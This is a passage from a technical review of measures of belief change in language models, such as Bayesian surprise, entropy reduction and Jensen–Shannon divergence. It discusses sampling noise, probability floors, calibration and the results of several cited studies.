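If a model reasons before answering, its reasoning becomes part of the probe's input. Reasoning that ends with "so this is sarcoidosis" makes "sarcoidosis" almost certain in the answer field, because the model only has to copy its own conclusion. The reading then measures how consistently the model repeats itself and indicates little about the strength of the evidence.

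Feng and colleagues' calibration results fit this explanation. Their measure, *expected calibration error*, groups readings by the leader's probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the leader was correct. Turning on reasoning raised the error in all seven models tested. It rose from 65.4% to 89.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.3% to 74.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, which was the best calibrated without reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it rose only from 36.8% to 39.7%. An error near 90% practically requires that the leaders hold at least 90% of the probability and are almost always wrong.

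The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by reasoning. With reasoning on, the models submitted a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases. Submitting ends the run, so the readings with reasoning come mostly from early turns, when the correct diagnosis is hard to identify. Still, a scorer that is near-certain on insufficient evidence is saturated regardless of the cause.

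**Sampling that favours a few answers.** In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) studied Twenty Questions with GPT-4o and other models of its generation. After two questions about a famous person, they drew 200 names independently. Although the prompt asked for a random person, suggested brainstorming a diverse pool and warned against the most famous figures, the samples mostly named a handful of people, including Vincent van Gogh. Overconfidence persisted at high temperatures and worsened as the conversation got longer.

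Their remedy is to rebuild the belief. They ask the model for varied names in batches, discard those that contradict an earlier answer, remove duplicates and give every remaining name the same probability. With GPT-4o, this method identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 25 using the model's raw beliefs. This result strongly supports using the rebuilt belief to choose questions. The rebuilt belief is less suited to measuring belief change, because the equal probabilities are an assumption and hide which name the model favours.

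**Decoding settings.** At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable next token, so repeated continuations should all reach the same answer, and the measured belief is one-hot by construction. Less extreme settings can also remove uncertainty. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, here 90%. If two tokens compete and temperature is applied first, as is usual, a token with an original probability above about 82% is always chosen.

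### What a unanimous sample can establish

Small samples can make a belief look more certain than it is. If the leading answer's true probability is 0.95, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that all 16 continuations end in it. The measured distribution is then one-hot, although the model would give another answer one time in twenty. The table gives the chance of a unanimous result for other cases.

| True probability of the leader | 16 samples | 100 samples |
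|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 37% |

A leading option with a true probability of only 83% will still be chosen in all 16 samples about 5% of the time, so 16 unanimous samples are weak evidence that a belief is near one-hot. Ruling out a probability below 98% by the same 5% standard would take 149 unanimous samples.

Sampling can also make an unchanged belief appear to change. Suppose a belief stays at 95% on A and 5% on B, and we estimate it twice from 16 continuations each. The two estimates will differ about 65% of the time, and the average difference across all pairs, including those that match, is 5.6 percentage points. Sampled entropy is also biased downward, averaging 0.163 nats in this example when the true value is 0.199.

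### How the floor decides the size of the surprise

Suppose all 16 continuations end in A before a step and all 16 end in B after it. B's estimated probability before the step is zero, so Bayesian surprise is infinite. If we replace each zero with a floor f and lower the leader to 1−f, the surprise becomes about ln(1/f). A floor of 0.001 gives 6.9 nats and a floor of 0.000001 gives 13.8, although nobody has measured B's old probability. The surprise shows that the leader changed, but not how much evidence changed it. The log-odds margin has the same problem and moves twice as far, by 13.8 or 27.6 nats for the same two floors.

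The choice of floor can alter published averages. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) studied how language models gather clinical evidence and had a model state probabilities for a list of diagnoses. When the correct diagnosis got exactly zero, Ling used a floor of 0.000001 to compute true-answer gain. Lowering the floor to 0.000000001 changed some average gains by up to 1.156 bits, although the model's stated probabilities stayed the same. The lower floor adds almost 10 bits to the gain at each step where the correct diagnosis rises from zero, so if this happened in 12% of steps, it would be enough to produce that shift.

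A floor tied to the number of samples is easier to defend. One common method adds half a count to every answer. With four answers, 16 out of 16 becomes 16.5 out of 18, or 0.917, and each of the others gets 0.028. If all 16 samples then move to a different answer, the surprise is 3.1 nats. With 100 samples, it is 5.2 nats. The surprise still doesn't measure the evidence, but very small probabilities appear only when there are enough samples to support them.

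### Lists that stop at the top twenty

Token probabilities avoid sampling error, but the software that serves models often returns only the 20 most probable tokens. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes *belief-shift probing*, which works within this limit. The method forces the model to answer at line breaks in its reasoning and reads the top 20 probabilities for the next token. It scores each step by comparing the lists before and after that step. These scores were a better guide than entropy to where a model should try alternative continuations.

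The two lists rarely contain exactly the same tokens. When a token is missing from one list, the method assigns it half the smallest probability on that list, then rescales the list to add up to one. This is more principled than an arbitrary floor because a missing token cannot have been more probable than the last one listed, though it could have been far less probable.

The floor also changes from step to step. Suppose the new leader was missing from the old list. If the last token on that list had a probability of 0.0001, the new leader's old probability becomes 0.00005 and the surprise is about 9.9 nats. If the last token had a probability of 0.0000001, the surprise is about 16.8 nats. Most of that difference could come from improbable tokens unrelated to the question. The paper avoids the Kullback–Leibler divergence because a single token that drops off a list could decide which step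 scores highest.

(For mathematics, the method reads only the first token of the answer. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, 12 and 18 begin with the same token, so a change from one to the other would be invisible.)

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, instead put all the probability outside the top tokens into one extra category, "other". They do this when comparing a smartphone-app agent's description of the next screen before and after it sees that screen. The extra category keeps the total right without inventing individual probabilities, but the comparison then misses any probability moving between unlisted tokens.

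They then add a term proportional to the average probability of "other". This suits their purpose of deciding when the agent should look up documentation, since a large "other" category is a sign of uncertainty. But the score is no longer zero when the belief stays the same. If "other" has a probability of 10% both times and the term has a weight of 1, two identical beliefs score 0.1.

### Measures with a ceiling

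There are two common substitutes for surprise that stay finite without any floor. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |new(a) − old(a)|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that has moved from some answers to others. The swap moves 0.97 from A to B, so its total variation is 0.97. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use this measure to track how far a belief moves between checkpoints.

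The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each belief with the average of the two, m:

JS = ½ D(old‖m) + ½ D(new‖m)

An answer's probability under either belief is at most twice its average across the two, so none of the logarithms can exceed ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit), and neither can the divergence. The swap scores 0.63 nats. Unlike surprise, the divergence does not depend on which belief comes first.

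The two substitutes, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can differ on small changes. If one of two answers rises from 50% to 60%, or from 0% to 10%, total variation is 0.1 both times. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.005 nats for the first change and 0.036 nats for the second, so it keeps some of Bayesian surprise's sensitivity to answers that had seemed impossible.

Near the ceiling, however, all pivots look alike. In the next table, two answers exchange their probabilities exactly.

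| Leader's probability before and after | Surprise (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.368 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 3.74 | 0.595 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 6.89 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.693 | 1.000 |

For a consistent reasoner, the exchange at 0.98 requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 2,401, while the exchange at 0.999999 requires a factor of about a trillion. Total variation is 0.96 for the first and 1.000 for the second, so it loses most of this difference. That matters if the small probabilities are accurate. If they come from a floor or a saturated scorer, the difference doesn't reflect evidence, and the bounded measures are the better choice.

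### What a change of temperature does

The scorer's temperature affects every measure of how far a belief moves. Raising it from 1 to 2 has the following effect on the swap.

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction (nats) | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise (nats) | 4.45 | 1.66 |
| Change in log-odds margin, A against B (nats) | −9.17 | −4.58 |
| Total variation | 0.97 | 0.72 |
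| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Changing the temperature only changes the units of log-odds, but it can change which of two steps has the higher surprise. For example, when B rises from 0.001% to 44% and A falls from almost 100% to 56%, the surprise at temperature 1 is 4.38 nats, slightly less than the swap's. At temperature 2 it is 2.02 nats, clearly more than the swap's 1.66.

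Whether it is legitimate to adjust the temperature depends on what the belief should represent. A raw probability of 98% means that the model, if forced to answer at temperature 1, would give that answer 98 times in 100. This is the right number for predicting what the model would do. Recalibration replaces it with an estimate of how often such an answer is correct, which is more useful for judging evidence.

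Recalibration requires questions with known answers, similar to those under study and read at similar points in the work. The usual method is to pick the temperature that gives the correct answers the best average logarithmic score. Suppose a scorer always gives 98% to one of two answers and is right 80% of the time. A temperature of 2.81 lowers its 98% to 80%, and the Bayesian surprise when the two answers exactly swap probabilities falls from 3.74 to 0.83 nats. The researcher should fix the temperature before looking at the steps of interest. Raising it merely to make entropy reductions larger is not justified, because this also magnifies noise.

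A temperature leaves exact zeros at zero, so it does not change a unanimous sample. It also preserves the order of the answers, so a scorer whose top answer is no better than a guess stays that way. In Feng and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B with reasoning was right in 11.3% of the cases it answered, where guessing among the ten diagnoses would score 10%. Recalibrating its probabilities to match that accuracy would make them almost uniform, and nearly all the measured belief change would disappear.

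### How much a belief moves when nothing has changed

A measured change in belief needs to be compared with the change that appears without new evidence. Ling's study, which is unusually informative about this, tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 181 cases that it could diagnose when it saw all the facts. In one condition, the model requested information piece by piece. In the other, it first saw every fact, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful ones. A fresh call to the model then received those facts in that order. At set points, the model divided its probability among 8 to 12 fixed diagnoses and "other" in a separate call.

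To test these readings, Ling measured the belief again in 120 situations after a change that should not affect it. The temperature was 0 throughout.

| What differed between the two readings | Same leader | Correlation of the correct diagnosis's probability | Correlation of entropy | Median Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4% | 0.867 | 0.556 | 0.081 |
| Order of the candidates | 65.4% | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.088 |
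| Wording of the prompt | 66.7% | 0.680 | 0.479 | 0.093 |
| Some unlikely candidates | 68.3% | 0.823 | 0.550 | 0.100 |

The median divergences are small, but they don't show how large the worst cases were. Even with an identical prompt, the leading diagnosis changed about a quarter of the time. Entropy was also much less repeatable than the probability of the correct diagnosis. When Ling compared 30 cases with readings from an earlier batch, the two sets of entropies correlated at only 0.082, and the study did not combine the batches.

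The main run was noisier still. With identical evidence, the leader changed in 37.5% to 52.9% of comparisons, and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.37 to 0.45 bits. One possible explanation for both figures is that the beliefs were often near one-hot, so most changes of leader scored close to the 1-bit ceiling and beliefs barely changed in the other comparisons. The noise would then consist largely of false pivots.

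The overall calibration error on the 120 situations was a modest 13.5%, but the average logarithmic loss was 3.63 nats, higher than the 2.2 to 2.6 nats that would result from spreading the probability equally over 9 to 13 options. A few correct diagnoses with a stated probability of zero can raise the average this much, because each one has a loss of 13.8 nats at Ling's floor.

Over the first three requests, the average divergence was 0.531 bits when the model gathered its own evidence and 0.633 bits when it received the facts chosen in hindsight. Judging by the controls, well over half of that divergence could have appeared without new evidence. The two conditions differed much more clearly in the probability of the correct diagnosis, which rose by 0.084 and 0.298 respectively. Random changes in a signed measure tend to cancel over many cases, but noise always adds to surprise, total variation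 and Jensen–Shannon divergence because they can never be negative.

One case shows why the direction of a belief change matters as well as its size. For a man with silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, three requests returned no information about his work or his X-rays, yet the belief moved by 0.855 bits and the probability of the correct diagnosis fell by 5 percentage points. The three facts chosen in hindsight, which included his exposure to silica, moved the belief by only 0.759 bits but raised that probability by 85 points.

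In this setting, the controls put the noise level for averages over many steps at about 0.45 bits (0.31 nats), so a mean divergence below that is no evidence that the steps moved the belief. A single step needs a stricter test. A reasonable one is to reread many beliefs without new evidence, compute the same measure for each pair of readings, and count a step only if its value exceeds 95% of theirs. But if a quarter of the rereadings change the leader, and most of those changes are large, the threshold will fall among the values these false pivots produce, and a genuine pivot will be hard to tell from noise even with a perfect measure.

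The remedy is to read each belief several times. In a separate experiment on 50 cases, Ling took four readings per situation, two with the candidates in their original order and two with altered orders, and used the median probability for each diagnosis. To estimate roughly how many readings are enough, suppose that every belief has two contenders and that independent readings agree 75.4% of the time. Each reading then picks the usual leader about 86% of the time. With a majority vote over five readings before the step and five after it, the leader would change by chance in just under 5% of cases. Real beliefs vary, and those close to a tie would need more readings.

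The noise level should be measured on the scorer in use, since scorers differ widely. Feng and colleagues inserted either repeated evidence or irrelevant text into their cases, neither of which adds diagnostic information. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Inserting such text is arguably a better control than repeating an identical prompt, because a real step also makes the context longer.

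Token probabilities may be steadier than stated ones. When Feng and colleagues reordered the earlier evidence, beliefs differed by an average of 0.009 to 0.044 nats (at most 0.063 bits) at the point where the evidence became sufficient. The comparison with Ling's figures is loose, because these differences cover only runs that had not already submitted a diagnosis, at a moment when the evidence pointed to one answer. Similar beliefs also did not guarantee similar behaviour, since across all cases reordering changed the final outcome 29.0% to 52.9% of the time.

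## Experiments that compare the measures on language models

An ideal experiment would measure a near-certain model's belief about the answer before and after each step, then check whether entropy reduction or Bayesian surprise better identifies the steps that matter. None of the six studies reviewed does this. Some show what entropy leaves out, some compare belief change with a different kind of entropy, and others use surprise without comparing it with an entropy-based measure.

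### Different beliefs with the same entropy

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that different beliefs can produce the same entropy profile, the list of entropies along a reasoning trace. In their example, the belief is (0.9, 0.1) throughout one trace and (0.1, 0.9) throughout another, so the entropy is 0.325 nats at every reading in both.

They then looked for this in sixteen open models on four benchmarks: GSM8K, algebra problems from MATH, simple arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). Each model wrote one trace of up to 600 tokens per question. Every 16 tokens, the researchers sampled 16 continuations to estimate the model's belief, so a 240-token trace required 256 continuations.

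To compare traces, they paired different models' answers to the same question, stretched both entropy profiles to the same length and computed the root-mean-square gap between them. They examined pairs with a gap of up to 0.2 nats. This limit is fairly strict, since it would exclude a pair in which one trace had unanimous samples throughout and the other always had one dissenting answer in 16, a gap of 0.234 nats. Traces with similar profiles could still differ in which answer led and whether the correct answer led. Those that reached the same result could differ in how they got there, for example by favouring the correct answer from the start or by switching to it later.

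This confirms that entropy profiles leave out information, but it does not show how often entropy misses a pivot. The paired traces come from different models, so one model may have given nearly all its probability to 12 throughout and the other to 18, with no change of belief in either. Some disagreements may also be near-ties. If one set of samples splits 8–8 and the other 9–7, the study counts the leading answers as different, although the entropies are 0.693 and 0.685 nats.

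The models are also small, with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, and mostly date from 2024. More capable models probably have narrower beliefs on these benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to saturated scorers.

Raising the decoding temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in four models made beliefs move further and settle later, but had less effect on how often the leader changed. The number of leader changes may therefore depend less on decoding settings than the distance beliefs move, though four models is a small sample.

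### Forking where the answer belief moves

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* uses belief change to choose where to fork when training a model by reinforcement learning. A fork returns to the point just before a step and lets the model continue several times, and comparing how often the continuations succeed gives an estimate of the step's value. Each fork takes compute, and the model learns almost nothing from a fork placed where the outcome is already settled. The method therefore forks just before the step with the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between consecutive answer beliefs.

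A mathematical bound supports this choice. If JS is the divergence in nats, the correct answer's probability cannot change by more than √(2·JS), so a step that scores 0.005 changes it by at most 10 percentage points. Entropy reduction gives no such bound, as the swap shows. The JS bound applies only to forced answers, not to the answer the model would eventually reach.

Before any training, the researchers tested how well different signals find the steps that change a model's chance of success. Four models from the Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 families solved problems from AIME 2025–2026 and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers estimated the success rate at up to 128 line breaks in each solution, using 16 completions at each one. Each method then picked ten line breaks. The researchers joined the success rates at those points with straight lines and added up the errors at all the line breaks.

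A belief-shift signal had the lowest error in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but the differences were small, as the average errors across the four models show.

| How the ten points were chosen | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Best signal from internal activations | 3.999 | 5.912 |
| Forced answers (the answer probe) | 4.071 | 5.988 |
| Next-token entropy | 4.100 | 6.041 |
| At random | 4.168 | 6.133 |
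| Best possible choice | 2.874 | 4.499 |

The answer probe is the only one of these signals that measures a belief in the sense used here, and it never ranked first. It beat next-token entropy in all eight combinations, but by at most 0.079. On both benchmarks, it closed less than a tenth of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice.

The contrast was larger in one solution to an AIME geometry problem, where the ten forks chosen by the answer probe captured 1.56 units of change in the success rate, compared with 0.44 for the entropy baseline. All ten of the probe's forks fell in the first 26% of the solution, where the model repeatedly set up an area calculation, got it wrong and corrected it. Six of the baseline's forks fell near the end, where all 16 completions succeeded at every point.

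Much of the 1.56 is probably noise. If the true success rate had stayed at 85%, two estimates from 16 completions each would still differ by about 0.10 on average, and the differences across ten forks would add up to about 1.0 by chance. The stronger evidence is that the baseline placed most of its forks where the outcome was already decided.

This baseline measures uncertainty about the *next token*, not the entropy of the answer belief, so the study does not test entropy reduction as defined earlier. Entropy reduction might have done much better on this solution. The model's answer was presumably stable near the end, so the entropy of its answer belief would have changed little there, and choosing forks by entropy reduction would have placed few in that part.

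### What happened in training

The researchers then trained three models, changing only where they placed the forks. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of each run's best checkpoint. In training, the next-token baseline used the average surprisal of the tokens in each segment.

| Model and subject | Midpoint | Next-token uncertainty | Answer probe | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
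| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

The answer probe helped OLMo on both mathematics and code. It also helped Nemotron on mathematics, but on Nemotron code it did slightly worse than always forking at the midpoint. On Qwen mathematics, it tied with next-token uncertainty. On Qwen code, all four methods finished within 0.8 points of one another, and next-token uncertainty led when the researchers compared the runs after equal amounts of training.

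A likely reason is that a fork is useful only if its continuations differ. In a small test, continuations from a trained Qwen model reached the original answer 63% of the time, while none of OLMo's 39 did. Even when a measure correctly finds the step where belief moved most, forking there can provide little to learn from.

The number of answer tokens read also affected the score. The mathematics runs read only the first token. Reading four raised OLMo's score from 23.3 to 26.8, but reading two lowered it to 22.8, so differences of half a point between runs probably mean little.

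Belief shift can also fail by peaking too late for a fork to change anything. Untuned models sometimes wrote repetitive or garbled solutions in which the forced answer barely changed until the line that stated the final answer, so the largest shift came at the end. For Qwen and Nemotron, the researchers therefore considered only the first half of each solution.

### Divergence and entropy difference side by side

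In *EvalQReason*, Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026) computed divergences and entropy differences on the same pairs of distributions. They had models with 7 billion parameters solve problems in numbered steps, averaged the next-token distributions over each step, and compared each step's average with the next step's.

For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, Kullback–Leibler divergence separated correct from incorrect solutions most clearly. On the easiest third of the problems, it was about 4 to 6 nats for correct solutions and 6 to 10 for incorrect ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence showed a similar but weaker pattern. Entropy difference varied widely and had no consistent direction.

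This result is weaker evidence for divergence than it appears, because the distributions cover the model's whole vocabulary instead of a list of answers, so the divergence mainly measures how much the wording changes. It can be large when a line of algebra is followed by a sentence of prose, even if the model's answer stays the same.

The study also uses the order D(old‖new), the reverse of Bayesian surprise, and adds 0.0000001 to every probability, which acts as a floor. Suppose that 40 tokens with a probability of 1% each almost disappear in the next step. They alone contribute 0.4 · ln(0.01/0.0000001), or 4.6 nats, so the floor could account for much of the reported divergence.

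Freja and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. The best AIME result they highlight is an AUC of 0.97, but the classifiers used all five of the study's measures, so this result does not show which measure helped. The test set may also have been small, since that classifier's other scores are consistent with 24 test problems, only three of them solved correctly. On medical questions, where the test sets were probably larger, no classifier had an AUC above 0.68.

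### Surprise in video

*SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian surprise to video. Its system, SPIKE, has a video model write several guesses about what will happen next. SPIKE computes the relative probabilities of these guesses before and after the model sees a new frame, and scores the frame by D(new‖old).

The test of SPIKE used 4,791 clips of mishaps in which annotators had marked the moment when things went wrong. The table shows how often each method's peak was close enough to that moment.

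| Method | Within 0.25 seconds | Within 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model whether each frame is surprising | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Best earlier method (F2C2V) | 39.5% | 69.5% |
| SPIKE | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| SPIKE with trained guesses | 62.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreement among people | 62.1% | 88.0% |

SPIKE was much better than earlier methods at exact timing, but no better when predictions only had to be within a second. It did far better than asking the same model directly, which is good evidence for comparing a model's beliefs instead of relying on its answers about surprise. Ravi and colleagues also used SPIKE to choose frames for a video model, which raised scores on five benchmarks by 1.0 to 4.5 points compared with evenly spaced frames.

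The localisation tests do not include entropy reduction computed from the same guesses, so they cannot show whether surprise is the better measure. A comparison would be easy to add because SPIKE already computes both beliefs.

SPIKE also depends on suitable guesses. Their probabilities add up to one, so a frame that makes every guess less plausible by the same factor has a surprise of zero. If the guesses are that a man will sit down, wave or leave, the score could be low when he falls through the floor. Reinforcement learning made the guesses more varied, which should make such failures less common.

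### When surprise also requires a change of mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to decide what a research agent should investigate. The agent receives a dataset, proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing and running code. GPT-4o judges each hypothesis true or false 30 times before seeing the test results and 30 times afterwards. The system converts the first 30 answers into a distribution over how likely the hypothesis is to hold, then adds the second 30 to get an updated distribution. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated distribution from the first.

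A result counts as surprising only if the average probability also crosses 50%. This condition is sensible because surprise can be high even when the more probable answer stays the same. The agent's reward in the search is 1 if the average crosses 50% and 0 otherwise, so the size of the divergence never affects which hypotheses it pursues.

Annotators with graduate training in science or engineering rated 1,620 hypotheses, and 67% of those found with this reward surprised them. The share was 11% when the reward was GPT-4o's direct report of surprise, 15% when it was the model's rating of how interesting a hypothesis was, and 21% when it was the model's rating of how useful it was. These results support comparing the model's answers before and after a test to track whether the leading answer changes, but they provide little evidence about the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

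The condition works badly for a near-certain model because it can miss the kind of reversal that such a model produces. Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 30 times before the test, then "false" 29 times and "true" once afterwards. Because the system adds the two sets together, the average falls only from 97% to 52%, and the system records no surprise. After a unanimous first set, only a unanimous reversal would count.

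Agarwal and colleagues combine the answers this way because GPT-4o seemed to ignore its earlier belief. It initially gave a 96% probability to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After reading 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, it gave 51%. Combining both sets of answers gave 74%. This is one example, and it doesn't show how much weight the earlier belief deserved.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues revised the system to let researchers give the second set of answers more weight. Doubling that weight would lower the average in the case above to 36%, which would count as a change of mind. The revision also replaced true-or-false answers with five grades, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because the old format overstated the model's beliefs. They attribute the overstatement to independent sampling, but the temperature of 0.7 is a more likely cause,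 since it turns a 75% belief into 83%.

The revision also dropped the Kullback–Leibler divergence in favour of the change in average probability, which the researchers considered sufficient and easier to interpret. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, that change is the same as total variation.

### Surprise relative to what a model has already learned

Another problem was that the original system prompted GPT-4o for its belief about each hypothesis without including what the agent had already discovered, so the same finding could count as surprising several times in slightly different forms.

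Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, tried to correct this. Before asking for the old belief, they showed the model, now GPT-5-mini, the 25 most similar earlier findings. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell 37%, from about 85 to 53. The update removed more than half of the original surprises but created some new ones.

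Human experts gave this some support. They examined 44 neuroscience and 32 social science hypotheses that the original system had counted as surprising. They judged that earlier findings were already informative for 30% of the neuroscience hypotheses and 25% of the social science ones.

These counts use a different definition of surprise, so comparing them with the other paper's counts would be misleading. The average probability must change by at least 0.3, but it no longer has to cross 50%. A fall from 95% to 60% counts even though the model still favours the hypothesis, while a fall from 60% to 40% does not.

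Using the updated beliefs as the reward did not by itself produce more discoveries. To make the search propose different hypotheses, Agarwal and colleagues also had to filter out those that earlier findings had largely settled, favour unfamiliar topics and remove duplicates. Together, these changes raised the number of surprises under the updated beliefs by 31%.

The same issue can arise with individual steps. If an agent reads each belief in a fresh call that omits some of its earlier evidence, old information will seem surprising again. The call that reads the belief before a step should include everything the agent had learned by then.

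### What a direct comparison would require

Entropy reduction always misses an exact swap, because entropy stays the same when two answers exchange probabilities. An experiment is needed to measure how often near-certain models make such swaps, and how many of the swaps reflect a real change in the answer the model would eventually reach.

The belief-shift branching data would be a good starting point because they include an answer belief and an estimated success rate at many points in each solution. Researchers could select the solutions whose beliefs are nearly one-hot at most points, then choose ten points by absolute change in entropy, ten by Bayesian surprise and ten by Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three selections would have to use the same forced answers and the same rule for missing tokens.

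Using 160 completions per point instead of 16 would also help. At a true success rate of 85%, it would reduce the average difference that chance produces between two estimates from about 0.10 to 0.03.

Success rates alone would also be an incomplete test. If a model moves from one wrong answer to another, its success rate may stay at zero, and a measure that correctly detects the change would get no credit. Recording the most common final answer among the completions would reveal such changes.

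## Adding readings over many steps and testing whether the changes are rational

A model rarely reaches its answer in one step, so we may want to add up a measure over a whole trace. Suppose a model starts with 25% on each of four answers, then becomes nearly certain of A, then of B, then of A again, and finally of B. Each near-certain belief has the same probabilities as in the swap. The table gives every measure for each of the four steps, the sum over the steps, and the value from comparing the first belief directly with the last.

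| Measure | To A | To B | Back to A | To B again | Sum | First belief to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction (nats) | 1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Change in log-odds, B against A | −4.585 | 9.17 | −9.17 | 9.17 | 4.585 | 4.585 |
| True-answer gain if B is correct (nats) | −3.219 | 4.585 | −4.585 | 4.585 | 1.366 | 1.366 |
| Bayesian surprise (nats) | 1.27 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 14.6 | 1.27 |
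| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.23 | 0.34 |
| Total variation | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3.64 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, the sum equals the direct comparison, which is the additivity that DeWeese and Meister wanted. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* uses this property to argue that rewarding each search for its entropy reduction serves the larger goal of reducing uncertainty. But a model that went straight from the uniform belief to B would get the same totals, so one can't tell from the totals that this model wavered.

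The other three measures are never negative, so their values can't cancel when added. Surprise totals 14.6 nats, compared with 1.27 for going straight to B, and the wavering accounts for the whole difference. Summed surprise is therefore useful for finding traces that waver, but it is a bad reward because each extra switch to A and back would add 8.9 nats without changing the final belief.

The total also depends on how often we read the belief. If we read it only after every second step, we see the uniform belief, then B, then B again, and the summed surprise is 1.27 nats. We can therefore compare totals only between traces read at similar intervals.

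### How much a rational belief should move

Changing one's mind is often the right response to evidence, so a large total change in belief does not by itself show that something is wrong. We need to know how much movement to expect from a consistent reasoner.

As noted earlier, such a reasoner's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs. To see why, take each possible observation o, multiply its probability by the probability that answer a would then have, and add up the results:

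Σ p(o) · p(a|o) = Σ p(a and o) = p(a)

A sequence of probabilities is a *martingale* if the expected value of the next one, given the evidence so far, equals the current one. If a model's next search were expected to raise its probability for A, that probability should already be higher. A large change can still be predictable, as long as the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

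Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this property into a test. Let p be an answer's probability before a step and p′ its probability after. They define *movement* as (p′ − p)² and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Subtracting the reduction in uncertainty from the movement gives:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

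When the step begins, p is fixed, and p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence arrives. With more than two answers, we sum both quantities over the answers.

One of their examples is the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and total movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. These outcomes are equally likely, so average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

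Augenblick and Rabin note that the same result holds when Bayesian surprise measures movement and entropy measures uncertainty, which is the equality of averages described earlier. They preferred squares for their simplicity and familiarity to economists. Squares also suit a near-certain model because a floor hardly affects them.

### What excess movement reveals

*Excess movement* is average movement minus average uncertainty reduction. It is positive when beliefs tend to fall back towards 50%, as they do after an overreaction. Suppose a scorer gives A 98% on evidence that supports only 80%, and the next step reveals the truth. Average movement is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.98², or 0.192. But uncertainty falls by only 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196, so average movement is almost ten times what it should be.

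Human forecasters come much closer to the standard. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events and over 3,000 forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. In a large sports betting market, they found the two nearly equal after removing rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

The test can miss errors. When the belief is 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the test cannot detect any error in the next step. A reasoner that ignores some of the evidence can also pass. A positive result does not identify the fault, because giving too little weight to one's earlier belief also produces excess movement.

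Opposite errors can also cancel over a whole trace. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, but underreacted to strong evidence. In betting and options markets, movement was too high early and tended to be too low near the end. Excess movement is therefore worth computing separately for the early and late steps of a trace.

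### How many pivots are too many

A single pivot doesn't show whether a model's belief changes are rational, so we have to measure how often pivots happen. A model with well-founded confidence of 98% will still be wrong one time in fifty, and good evidence should then change its answer.

Suppose a scorer gives A 98%, so "not A" has 2%. Let q be the chance that "not A" ever reaches 98%, and imagine stopping the trace if it does. The average probability of "not A" at the end must still be 2%. It is at least 98% in the traces we stopped and at least zero in the others, so 0.98q cannot exceed 0.02:

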